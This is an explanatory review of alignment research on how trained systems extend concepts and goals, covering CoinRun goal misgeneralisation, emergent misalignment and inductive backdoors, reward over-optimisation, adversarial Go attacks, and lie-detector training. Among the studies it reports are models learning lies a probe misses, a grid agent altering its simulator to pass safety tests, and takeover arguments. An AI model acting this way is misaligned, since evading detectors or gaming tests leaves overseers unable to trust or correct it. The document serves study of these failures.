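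The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activations for patterns that were stronger in the lines of play it chose than in those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it passed two tests. Another network had to be able to learn it from examples, which according to Kim ruled out 96% of the candidates, and AlphaZero's games had to account for it better than human games did. Four leading grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

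Each player had only 12 to 16 puzzles before the lesson and as many after it, so the smallest gain was one extra puzzle solved. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may also have varied in difficulty. The players' comments are better evidence that they had met something new. In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated to that square. The weakness later made it possible to trade the queen for two lesser pieces and a lasting advantage. The grandmaster called the idea clever once he had seen it.

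The lessons failed to teach another concept, which involved giving up material in return for space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected its move in a new position afterwards. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. Human players learn early to bring the king to safety, but AlphaZero gives that less priority when it can gain space. It might therefore have every chess concept that people have and still play in ways they find unnatural. Similarly, an AI could have our concepts of safety, freedom and comfort but trade them off in ways no person would.

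The experiment is encouraging for efforts to understand advanced systems, because experts learned some superhuman ideas from a few examples. But they could trust AlphaZero's unfamiliar moves because AlphaZero wins. If a system made an unfamiliar judgement about flourishing, people would have no independent result to show whether it was an insight or a mistake.

### From captions to values

The 2026 dispute concerns photographs, video clips and sounds with their captions, and the human studies mostly use objects and single words, so neither shows whether models agree with one another, or with us, about harm or consent. Some evidence hints that agreement weakens as the material becomes more abstract. *Aligned Machine* (2026) tested systems that turn text and images into lists of numbers, and found that they matched human comparisons best for pairs of images (59–64% of the time) and worst for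 pairs of texts, where some systems matched less than half the time. This is weak evidence because the text part had only 100 comparisons, but it is relevant because people state their values mostly in text.

Agreement between models also doesn't show what their shared concepts represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies an old problem from the philosophy of mind. An internal state that responds to dogs also responds to the pattern of light that dogs reflect, and sometimes to a horse in bad light. Even if two systems share exactly the same state, we can't tell from the match which of these it represents. If two hospital agents both track the signed form instead of the patient's agreement, their representations of consent will match perfectly, but both will mistake the sedated patient's signature for consent.

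Unfamiliar cases are even harder to test. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, published in 2026, compared how people and models relate sentences to one another. The match was moderate to high for sensible sentences. For nonsense sentences it was lower and varied more between models, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.75 for the GPT model and close to zero for Llama. Nonsense sentences are about the least familiar cases these comparisons include, though they are not new moral problems.

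Averaging makes this worse because it can hide differences on rare cases. If a model and a person arranged 990 ordinary cases of consent identically but shared no neighbours for ten strange ones, their average overlap would be 0.99. That is higher than any figure in the 2026 dispute, yet concept extrapolation is about the ten strange cases.

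## Experiments on how trained systems extend a goal to new situations

Because strange cases are rare, some researchers create them. They train a system in situations where the intended concept and a proxy always go together, then test which one it follows when the two would lead to different behaviour. The first such experiments on goals used agents that play simple video games, and later ones used language models.

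### A coin at the right-hand end

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and lava, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on many different levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

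In goal misgeneralisation, a system that behaved well in training competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, such as an agent falling into lava in unfamiliar surroundings. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because incompetence only causes accidents, while a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

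In every training level, getting the coin and going right earned the same reward, so the rewards alone couldn't teach the agent to prefer the coin. Going right also seems easier to learn, since the agent doesn't have to recognise anything. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy depends on simpler features or is met more often along the way.

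Another of their games shows how a means can become a goal. The agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and fetching them took time.

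In a third game, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake if the designers cared about shape but not if they cared about colour, and the training didn't distinguish between the two. Armstrong's imaginary machine for sorting red cubes had the same problem.

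More varied training helped. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, agents went for it far more often at test time. The effect was weaker in a maze game where the goal was always near one corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the goal could appear in quite a large area. In both cases the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had built the ambiguity into the training themselves.

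### Two hypotheses and one answer

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to correct the agent's goal without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), works as follows:

1. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the far right and keeps examples of situations that did and didn't earn a reward. Each example combines two successive images of the game with a code for the agent's action.
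2. It explores 50 new levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly to the right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps. It receives no rewards.
3. The algorithm compares the new images with the old examples and produces two hypotheses about what the reward was for. One corresponds to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looks at one typical image for each hypothesis and picks the correct one. This choice is a single bit of information.
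5. The agent trains for another 100,000 time steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

Armstrong and colleagues also built a "prudent" agent that skips the human choice and maximises the average of the two rewards. They tested each agent on 50,000 new levels and compared it with a fixed policy that only runs and jumps to the right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the fixed policy |
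|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 55.5% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.1% | 3.6 points |
| Prudent agent, pursuing both hypotheses | 65.4% | 9.9 points |
| ACE agent with one human answer | 71.7% | 16.2 points |

The fixed policy shows how often an agent gets the coin by chance. The standard agent got it only slightly more often, perhaps because it had learned to survive the monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and got the coin.

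The prudent agent is a small working example of the conservative strategy that Armstrong proposed for happy people and videos of happy people. That strategy depends on diminishing returns, and CoinRun has something similar because each level gives each reward only once. Once an agent reaches the right-hand end, it can improve its score only by getting the coin. The two goals also conflict very little, as the coin is often on the way. CoinRun is therefore a favourable case for a compromise, and the result doesn't help with opposed goals such as a high and a low bank balance.

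Armstrong and colleagues correctly report that the ACE agent's gain over the fixed policy was more than four times the standard agent's. The improvement looks smaller when measured by the share of levels in which the agent missed the coin, which fell from about 41% for the standard agent to 28% for the ACE agent. We don't know how many of the remaining failures came from the wrong goal, since some agents probably died on the way to the coin. The paper also has no comparison with an agent trained on randomly placed coins from the start, which would show how well an agent with the right goal can do.

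The experiment shows that, at least in one game, an algorithm can find the intended goal among its candidates after seeing new situations without rewards. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check why it works or whether it would find the right candidates elsewhere. The agent could also explore 50 levels safely before its behaviour counted, and an agent running a hospital would not have that opportunity.

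Neither the old levels nor the new ones contain any evidence that the designers wanted the coin, so the person's brief answer supplies a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires. ACE reduces that assumption to a choice between two pictures. That choice is easy here because everyone knows what the coin is for, but a person might find it much harder to choose between two pictures of a flourishing society. Armstrong and colleagues expect that agents will eventually make such choices themselves, but leave that to later papers.

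### Happy faces and double digits

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, had already tried the idea on still images. Its *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduced HappyFaces, a set of face photographs with a word written across each. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD". An algorithm also gets unlabelled images, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or a straight face with "HAPPY". It has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without being told that these are the features.

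A conventional classifier would probably go by the word rather than the expression, because the word is more prominent. If the developers wanted to recognise emotions, that would be a complete failure, and a more powerful system with the same goal might write "HAPPY" on things. But if they wanted to read text, going by the expression would be the failure. Aligned AI therefore wants the algorithm to find both interpretations and ask a person about one conflicting image. The answer also determines how to classify all the others.

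The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which face and word conflict. A lower rate makes the task harder, because the algorithm has less evidence that the two features can conflict. It is also more realistic, since conflicting cases will often be rare when a system first encounters them. An earlier method called DivDis tended to work best at a mix rate of about 50%. Aligned AI's method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%. That score is good but less impressive than it may look, because it is an average over both classifiers. An algorithm that read the words perfectly and used the same classifier for expressions would get all the words and half the expressions right, for a score of 0.75.

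One commenter objected that this no longer tests behaviour in unfamiliar situations, since the algorithm sees many conflicting images before the test. To the commenter, it looked more like a problem of sorting unlabelled data into groups. An algorithm could sort the images into four groups and use the labels to identify the two familiar ones. It could then build one classifier by assigning a label to each unfamiliar group, and the other by swapping those two labels. The commenter doubted that this simple method would win the benchmark, but it shows how much easier the task becomes when the groups are distinct and contain many images.

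Another commenter asked how to stop people from cropping the images so that one classifier received only the face and the other only the word. The answer was that this would be cheating, because it uses a person's knowledge of what the features are. The commenter who had raised the grouping objection replied that a customer buying a safety system would want the engineers to use that knowledge. Aligned AI agreed and said it saw the method as an addition to a model that knowledgeable engineers already monitor.

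Armstrong was more interested in which features count. People who look at his images of one digit above another instinctively see two features, the top and bottom digits. But as he pointed out on AXRP, an algorithm could use hundreds, such as the upper-left curve of a zero, and each would be enough to classify the training images. The unlabelled data determine which features are worth separating. Images of a zero above a one give a reason to separate the two digits, while images of digits whose left and right halves don't match would give a reason to separate the halves.

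Armstrong regarded this as a theoretical insight gained from practical work. It also means that an AI whose data never contain a smile without happiness won't flag the difference. Aligned AI said its ultimate aim was to detect the ambiguity from a single image, or even from a hypothetical image that the system predicts. Using a hypothetical image would require a model that could predict a drugged person's smile before seeing one, and neither HappyFaces nor CoinRun tested that ability.

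### Training on the levels where a proxy fails

Another approach is to search for the situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy and train on them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this with a quantity called regret. If *V*(π, θ) is the score that policy π can expect on level θ, and *V*\*(θ) is the best expected score of any policy on that level, the regret is

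*G*(π, θ) = *V*\*(θ) − *V*(π, θ).

Standard training optimizes a policy's average score over a fixed mixture of levels. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses levels to make the policy's regret as large as possible, and the policy is trained to keep that worst-case regret as small as possible.

Suppose a mouse gets 1 point for finding the cheese in a maze and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99 of every 100 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner scores 0.99 on average, out of a possible 1. Real training never reaches a perfect optimum, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best score, it can end with the corner-running policy. If the cheese is elsewhere in nine out of ten mazes after training, the same policy averages only 0.1.

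Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in general that when the share of training levels that penalise the proxy is no larger than the training's tolerance, some policy within that tolerance will pursue the proxy in deployment. Under minimax regret, the adversary would give the corner-running mouse only mazes with the cheese outside the corner, where the mouse's regret is 1. Since the mouse can see which maze it is in, some policy is optimal in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 on any mixture of the mazes.

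The first theorem shows that standard training permits a bad policy, not that training will find one. Langosco and colleagues' result with 2% random coins suggests that training often finds a better one. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' own experiments on small grid mazes, though, standard training did produce goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, especially the more advanced ones, but they sometimes failed too because they didn't always find the minimax policy.

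The paper states that its guarantee assumes developers can train on the levels where the goals diverge and have a reliable reward there. A simulator can often provide such levels for a robot, but a reliable reward is harder to get, because rewards are most likely to be wrong in unusual cases. Under minimax regret, an adversary could find the case of the patient with a partly artificial brain, but someone would still have to define flourishing for that patient. ACE, by contrast, can do without rewards in the new cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the correct goal will be among its candidates.

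### Soares's criticism

In July 2022, before the CoinRun result, Nate Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that most alignment research, including concept extrapolation, was aimed at the wrong problem. His main concern is the "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training while its alignment doesn't. He thinks nobody would know how to keep such a system aimed at even a simple physical goal, such as making as much diamond as possible.

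By that standard, Soares considers getting an AI to ask for labels on ambiguous data a shallow idea, though still worth implementing. It could help developers specify a goal if they already had a way to make a powerful AI pursue it, but it doesn't provide one. His colleague Rob Bensinger added that making image classifiers more cautious and making a highly general AI safe are different problems, like building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. He worried that success with classifiers would give the field a false sense of progress.

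Armstrong replied that he wanted to tie goals to capabilities by making every change in an AI's model of the world trigger an update of the reward, so that an increase in capability would immediately lead to an increase in alignment, "or at least alignment changes". In HappyFaces, the unlabelled images stand for the new model, and noticing that two features could explain the labels is the first step of the update. He had chosen a narrow example because he thought philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could, perhaps only temporarily. His colleague Rebecca Gorman agreed that the problem for advanced systems isn't just a larger version of the one for classifiers, but argued that researchers needed a smaller version to start with.

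Soares mainly concluded from this that they wanted alignment to generalise when capabilities did. Armstrong later objected that asking a person was a minor part of the programme. An AI could also act conservatively across all its candidate goals, extrapolate from how people answer questions, or discard candidates that amount to tampering with its own reward.

Armstrong's experiments test whether a system can find the intended extension of a concept, while Soares asks whether any concept will keep guiding a powerful system's behavior. The CoinRun experiment doesn't answer Soares's question, because once a person has chosen the coin as the goal, the ACE agent learns to pursue it through ordinary reinforcement learning. That same process earlier turned a reward for coins into a habit of going right. It works the second time because the coin is no longer always at the right.

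Soares expects the dangerous gains in ability to come largely from outside this kind of training, much as people acquired most of their technology through culture rather than genes. An AI might learn a great deal while operating, with no retraining step at which to update its reward. The weight of his criticism therefore depends on how likely this is, and other alignment researchers who discussed his post thought the sharp left turn unlikely.

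He also said that his view does not predict that language models will find moral questions mysteriously harder than other questions, so he would not count good answers to them as evidence against it. Experiments are more informative when they change a model's training and then observe how its behaviour changes elsewhere.

### Values and writing styles

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test for language models similar to CoinRun. They showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user between two AI assistants. For example, the user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The examples support both answers equally, so the prediction shows whether the model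 extended the user's preference for a value or for a style.

Nine widely used models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and all scored below 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The paper illustrates the practical risk with a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that wrongly infers a preference for family doctors will steer the patient away from a specialist who explains things well.

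The test's ambiguity doesn't fully explain the models' results. Nothing in the examples shows that the user cares more about avoiding harm than about formality, and both options express a respectable value, so the formal assistant isn't a bad choice. But this ambiguity would explain a score near 50% better than one of 30%, and it can't explain why the models stayed below 50% when the researchers explicitly told them to follow the deeper value.

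The wording of the options may be part of the reason. In one of the published examples, an assistant "actively adjusts its analytical approach based on user interactions", which states the superficial feature almost literally. A reader has to infer the value from a vaguer phrase about limiting negative impacts on people. If that example is typical, the proxy was easier to see than the value, as the printed word was for the HappyFaces classifiers. The models are also from 2025, and they learned the pattern from a prompt, without any change to their weights. Fine-tuning can produce very different results.

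### Insecure code and old bird names

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't mention them to the user. The examples contained nothing about people, politics or AI. Yet on selected open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

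The controls are the most informative part of the experiment. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, so training on code in general wasn't the cause. In another version, the user asked for insecure code to use in a security course and the assistant supplied the same code, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this control as defining the phenomenon. The flaws were identical in both versions, so the spread of misalignment to other subjects must have depended on what the exchange implied about the assistant's intentions.

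In December 2025, Betley and another group of colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which used even more innocuous training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give bird names from a nineteenth-century book, many of which have since changed. The model then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, when asked about recent inventions, it named the electrical telegraph. Models trained on modern bird names didn't do this.

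The same researchers wrote 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each answer was harmless and none identified him by itself, so someone checking the data one item at a time would have found nothing to remove. A model fine-tuned on them took on the character of Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

Another of their experiments is relevant to concepts that flip at an arbitrary date. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the goals of that film's malevolent Terminator. Unlike the reversal in Daniel Filan's blockchain example, which nothing in the world would explain, this one was explained by a film the model knew about, so a rule against reversals "for no reason" would not have excluded it.

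### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The insecure code is consistent with at least two kinds of assistant, one that sabotages code but is otherwise ordinary and one that is malicious in general. Every training example fits both, just as every CoinRun training level fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the right-hand wall. So what the model learns depends on which was easier to learn from its starting point. Human writing often features characters who are malicious in general, but rarely an assistant that only sabotages code.

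*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found evidence for this inside models. It identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before any fine-tuning and were related to the kind of character the model plays. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data had these directions in common. Removing the activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned caused misalignment, and larger additions caused more, up to a rate of 45.4%.

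They also tested whether the misalignment was only a side effect of fine-tuning, which changes many weights at once and might alter other behaviour while improving performance on the narrow task. If so, blocking changes to the weights along the same directions should have lowered the rate, but it stayed at 26.6%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse, as one would expect if each subject were further evidence about a single character.

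Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to teach the narrow task without the broad effect by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned outside the training task. They also showed that the effect varies across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could partly predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

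*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested, and notes that existing explanations are hard to test against each other because they rest on different training set-ups. The measured rates are uncertain too. Most of these studies use another language model to judge the answers, and re-scoring identical answers with a different judge or threshold can change the rate substantially. The usual measure also doesn't separate a malicious model from one that fine-tuning has simply damaged. The paper therefore tracks eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, reports coherence and capability alongside them, and pairs each harmful dataset with a matching harmless one. These problems make a figure such as 20% or 27.7% a poor estimate of how common the effect is. They matter less for comparisons within one study, such as that between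 secretly insecure code and the same code for a security course.

### Recognisable concepts that nobody predicted

These results may encourage supporters of the solved-by-default view. The models generalized from their training using concepts that people also have, such as malice, the nineteenth century and a particular dictator. The security-course control suggests that they were sensitive to intent, which is very important in human morality. If a few thousand examples of sabotage can bring out a general concept of a bad character, examples of good conduct might do the same for a good character. On this reading, emergent misalignment shows that the right concepts are already in the model and that a small amount of training can bring them out.

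These experiments are good evidence that models sometimes generalise along human concepts, but much weaker evidence that they usually do. The researchers measured misalignment by asking a judge whether answers were misaligned, and the bird effect by looking for signs of the nineteenth century. A model that had changed in a way people have no word for would have scored as normal or incoherent on both tests. Researchers are also more likely to notice and publish a change they can name.

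The results support the open-problem view mainly because they were a surprise. Experts surveyed before Betley and colleagues published the first result found it highly unexpected. People could explain it afterwards, but a developer needs to predict such results before training. The old bird names are an even clearer case, since a natural reading of that dataset is that the developer wants old bird names. The model learned to supply them, but it also learned something about the date that nobody had asked for.

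The CoinRun agent learned something cruder than its designers intended, and the models in the *Deep Value Benchmark* also tended to follow the cruder of two patterns. The models in Betley's experiments instead learned something broader and more abstract than the task they were trained on. Designers therefore can't rely on trained systems to consistently learn either the most superficial pattern in their data or the deepest one.

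Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that some prediction is possible. If a model's activity before fine-tuning contains information about where misalignment will appear, a developer might use it as a warning. But someone first had to know to measure misalignment. A harder test would give forecasters a new dataset and access to the model before it is trained on that dataset, then ask them to predict which changes fine-tuning will cause in unrelated conversations.

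The hospital from the earlier example could face this problem if it fine-tuned its scheduling agent on several decades of its own records to teach it the right format for consent forms. Many of the older records would come from a time when doctors commonly decided for their patients. The agent might learn only the format, or it might also learn that period's idea of consent. People would recognise either concept, and the agent's forms for routine operations could look the same in both cases.

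## What happens when an optimiser presses on a learned concept

The hospital could test its fine-tuned agent on a few thousand routine operations and find nearly every decision correct. That would be good evidence about routine operations, but much weaker evidence about a system that searches a huge number of possible plans for the one that scores highest, because such a search tends to pick plans whose scores are too high.

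Suppose a model scores care plans by how well patients would do under them. For 99% of possible plans, the score equals the plan's true quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The other 1% keep patients so sedated that they never complain. These plans have a true quality of 0, but the model scores them at 12. If a plan is acceptable when its true quality is above 5, the model classifies 99% of plans correctly. A planner draws some plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

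| Plans considered | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true quality | Chance that it is a sedation plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 10% |
| 100 | 11.2 | 3.6 | 63% |
| 500 | 12.0 | 0.1 | 99% |

A little search improves care because it finds good ordinary plans. With much more search, the optimiser almost always chooses sedation, even though the score keeps rising and the model's accuracy has not changed.

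The damage depends on where the errors are as well as how many there are. If the 1% were excellent plans scored at 0, the model would still be 99% accurate, and the planner would only miss some good options. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the extreme case of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output. This score still ranks the outputs perfectly, so no amount of selection does any harm.

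### Over-optimising a learned reward

Developers run a similar search when they fine-tune a chatbot on human feedback. They train a reward model to predict which of two replies people prefer, then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues studied this using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. As the chatbot moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, as true quality does in the table. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), larger proxy models gave better gold scores, while chatbot size made little difference across the two sizes tested.

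More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained chatbot's replies have moved from the original's. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation brings no reliable benefit and may do harm. Ignoring constants, a developer with 1,000 comparisons who wants to double the useful *K* needs a million, and the improvement then grows by only about 41%. The derivation assumes that comparing two replies reveals nothing about a third, which is pessimistic. But the formula also fitted experiments with real reward models very well.

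True quality doesn't always fall much. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models against learned rewards and found that 41% to 66% of the final gain in the proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off and barely declined. They attribute the small decline to the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the decline was somewhat larger in an exploratory run with a looser penalty.

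They also compared two reward models that were equally accurate on held-out comparisons, at 79.8%. Neither checked facts, but one gave higher scores to confident details and the other to displays of diligence. The researchers trained chatbots against each reward model, then asked them about 300 studies, towns and other things that don't exist. Chatbots trained against the first invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before this training. Those trained against the second did so in only 17% and 30%, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. A developer who knew only the accuracy figure could not have predicted which behaviour would result.

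In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on 320 held-out examples, while its answers became longer and fuller of citations and legal jargon. It went from right to wrong on 141 of those examples and from wrong to right on only four. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a subtler problem in robots trained on visual rewards. They completed their tasks more often, but a specific semantic failure also became more common in tasks that depended on an object's position or colour. A rising average, even of true success, can therefore hide the fact that a learned concept is getting worse in particular cases.

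### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Researchers have also tested learned concepts in the board game Go, against opponents trained to exploit them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The attacker won more than 97% of games, although it played Go badly by normal standards. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that KataGo did not recognise in time. Human experts learned to carry out the same attack without a computer's help. The danger is not subtle, since amateurs easily learn to recognise it.

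Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice on positions from the attack.** The improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker. After further training against the new version, the attacker won 92% of games, and this training took only 8% of the computing power that the defence had used.
- **An arms race.** The researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender was good against earlier attackers, but a new one beat it in 81% of games with less than 5% of the defender's computing power.
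- **A different type of neural network.** They trained a professional-level program on a transformer-based vision design, in case KataGo's usual design was to blame. Ring attacks beat it too.

The defences made attacks harder. When the arms-race defender searched very deeply before each move, its last opponent won 42% of games, and the 81% attacker was also less effective against deeper search. But most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. The defenders had learned to recognise the many rings they had seen without learning the general concept.

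The planner in a care-planning model could act as the Go attackers did, even though nobody is trying to trick the model, because it also searches for whatever gets a particular result from a fixed evaluator. The attackers could query KataGo as often as they liked, and a planner with a built-in concept of patient welfare could query that concept just as freely. The analogy is weaker if the planner considers only a few ordinary plans.

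### Training against a lie detector

Training against a learned concept can also work. For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 paired replies, one truthful and one contradicted by information in the prompt. In one example, a finance chief asks an AI app about rumours of a problem, and the app's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The researchers trained a probe to detect lies from the internal activity of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They then gave a reward of 1 to truthful replies, 2 to lies that the probe missed and −1 to lies that it caught. The high reward for undetected lies represents raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood when they don't notice that it is false.

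The original model lied in 22% of its replies. After reinforcement learning with a probe that caught 95% of the lies in the dataset, it lied in 8%. After training instead with a probe that caught 57%, it lied in 93%.

The second result isn't simply due to lying being profitable. If a probe catches a share *t* of lies at random, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*,

which is 0.29 when *t* is 0.57. Truthful replies earn 1, so a model that couldn't tell which lies would pass should have become honest. The trained model had instead learned to produce the kind of lie that the probe missed, and nearly all its replies scored below the probe's threshold.

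For training to favour honesty, the probe had to catch most lies, and Cundy and Gleave recommend a rate above 90%. With a probe that caught about 70%, the result depended on how strongly training penalised departures from an honest starting model. A strong penalty pushed lying towards zero, but with a weak one about 90% of replies were undetected lies. Training on a fixed set of replies, without trying out new ones, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because the model had little chance to find lies the probe missed.

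The fall from 22% to 8% may overstate what the probe achieved, because the model already lied little after an earlier stage of ordinary fine-tuning. The probe also used the original model's internal activity as input, so the trained model could evade it only by changing its wording. Cundy and Gleave are unsure what would happen with much larger models. Their probes were more accurate on larger models, but a more capable reward model could learn from fewer examples which lies go undetected.

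These results fit the care-plan example fairly well. Training against an imperfect concept is safest when the concept has few exploitable errors and the optimiser can't search far for them.

### The argument from extreme optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect a superintelligence to search very far. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training selects whatever drives happen to produce rewarded behaviour, which will leave an AI with a complicated mix of strange drives. Their strangeness may not show during training. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares compared this to human taste. Early humans ate roughly what they needed to survive and reproduce, so an observer might have concluded that their appetites served reproduction well. The mismatch became obvious only when people were clever enough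 to manufacture unhealthy food that tasted better.

The book adds that among many drives, at least one will probably be open-ended, so the AI could always do slightly better with more matter and energy. It might leave us some of both if it needed us or cared about us. But the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* argue that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it would destroy us as a side effect of pursuing something else.

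An older version of the argument concerned near misses, such as an AI that valued everything people value except music and freedom. Yudkowsky has said the book doesn't rely much on this version, because he expects current methods to miss by more. He expects an AI's goals to look roughly right in training but to have their maximum somewhere very different. The care-plan model has this defect, since it scores ordinary plans perfectly but gives its highest score to sedation.

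*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal version, in which an agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed objective defined over outcomes. In one example, an AI managing an electricity grid has to minimise outages while passing simulated safety tests. It raises the limits at which equipment shuts down to protect itself, which prevents small outages but risks a catastrophic one, and then alters the simulator so that it still passes. A random or incompetent agent would be harmless here because doing this much damage takes skill.

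Their theorem gives a minimum amount of information about the designers' preferences that a safe objective must contain. In simplified form it is

*D*/*p* bits,

where *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and *D* grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a realistic coding agent, *D* might be terabytes and 1/*p* millions or billions, which would make a safe objective practically impossible to specify. Other assumptions give a far smaller number. If one outcome in a hundred is acceptable, the agent has to reach an acceptable one half the time, and *p* is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than a third of a megabyte.

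The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between them. Supporters of the solved-by-default view would reject this premise, since they expect a model's concept of harm to apply to many outcomes that no one has labelled. The theorem therefore shows how bad extreme optimisation is for an agent without such concepts, but not that trained models lack them. Marklund and colleagues also prove that some imperfect objectives do more good than harm if the agent optimises them only moderately.

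### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his reply to the book, agrees that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard would produce a nearly worthless world, and that current methods probably won't get such goals exactly right. But he thinks developers only need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and that this leaves much more room for error than building one whose goals they would be happy to see pursued without limit.

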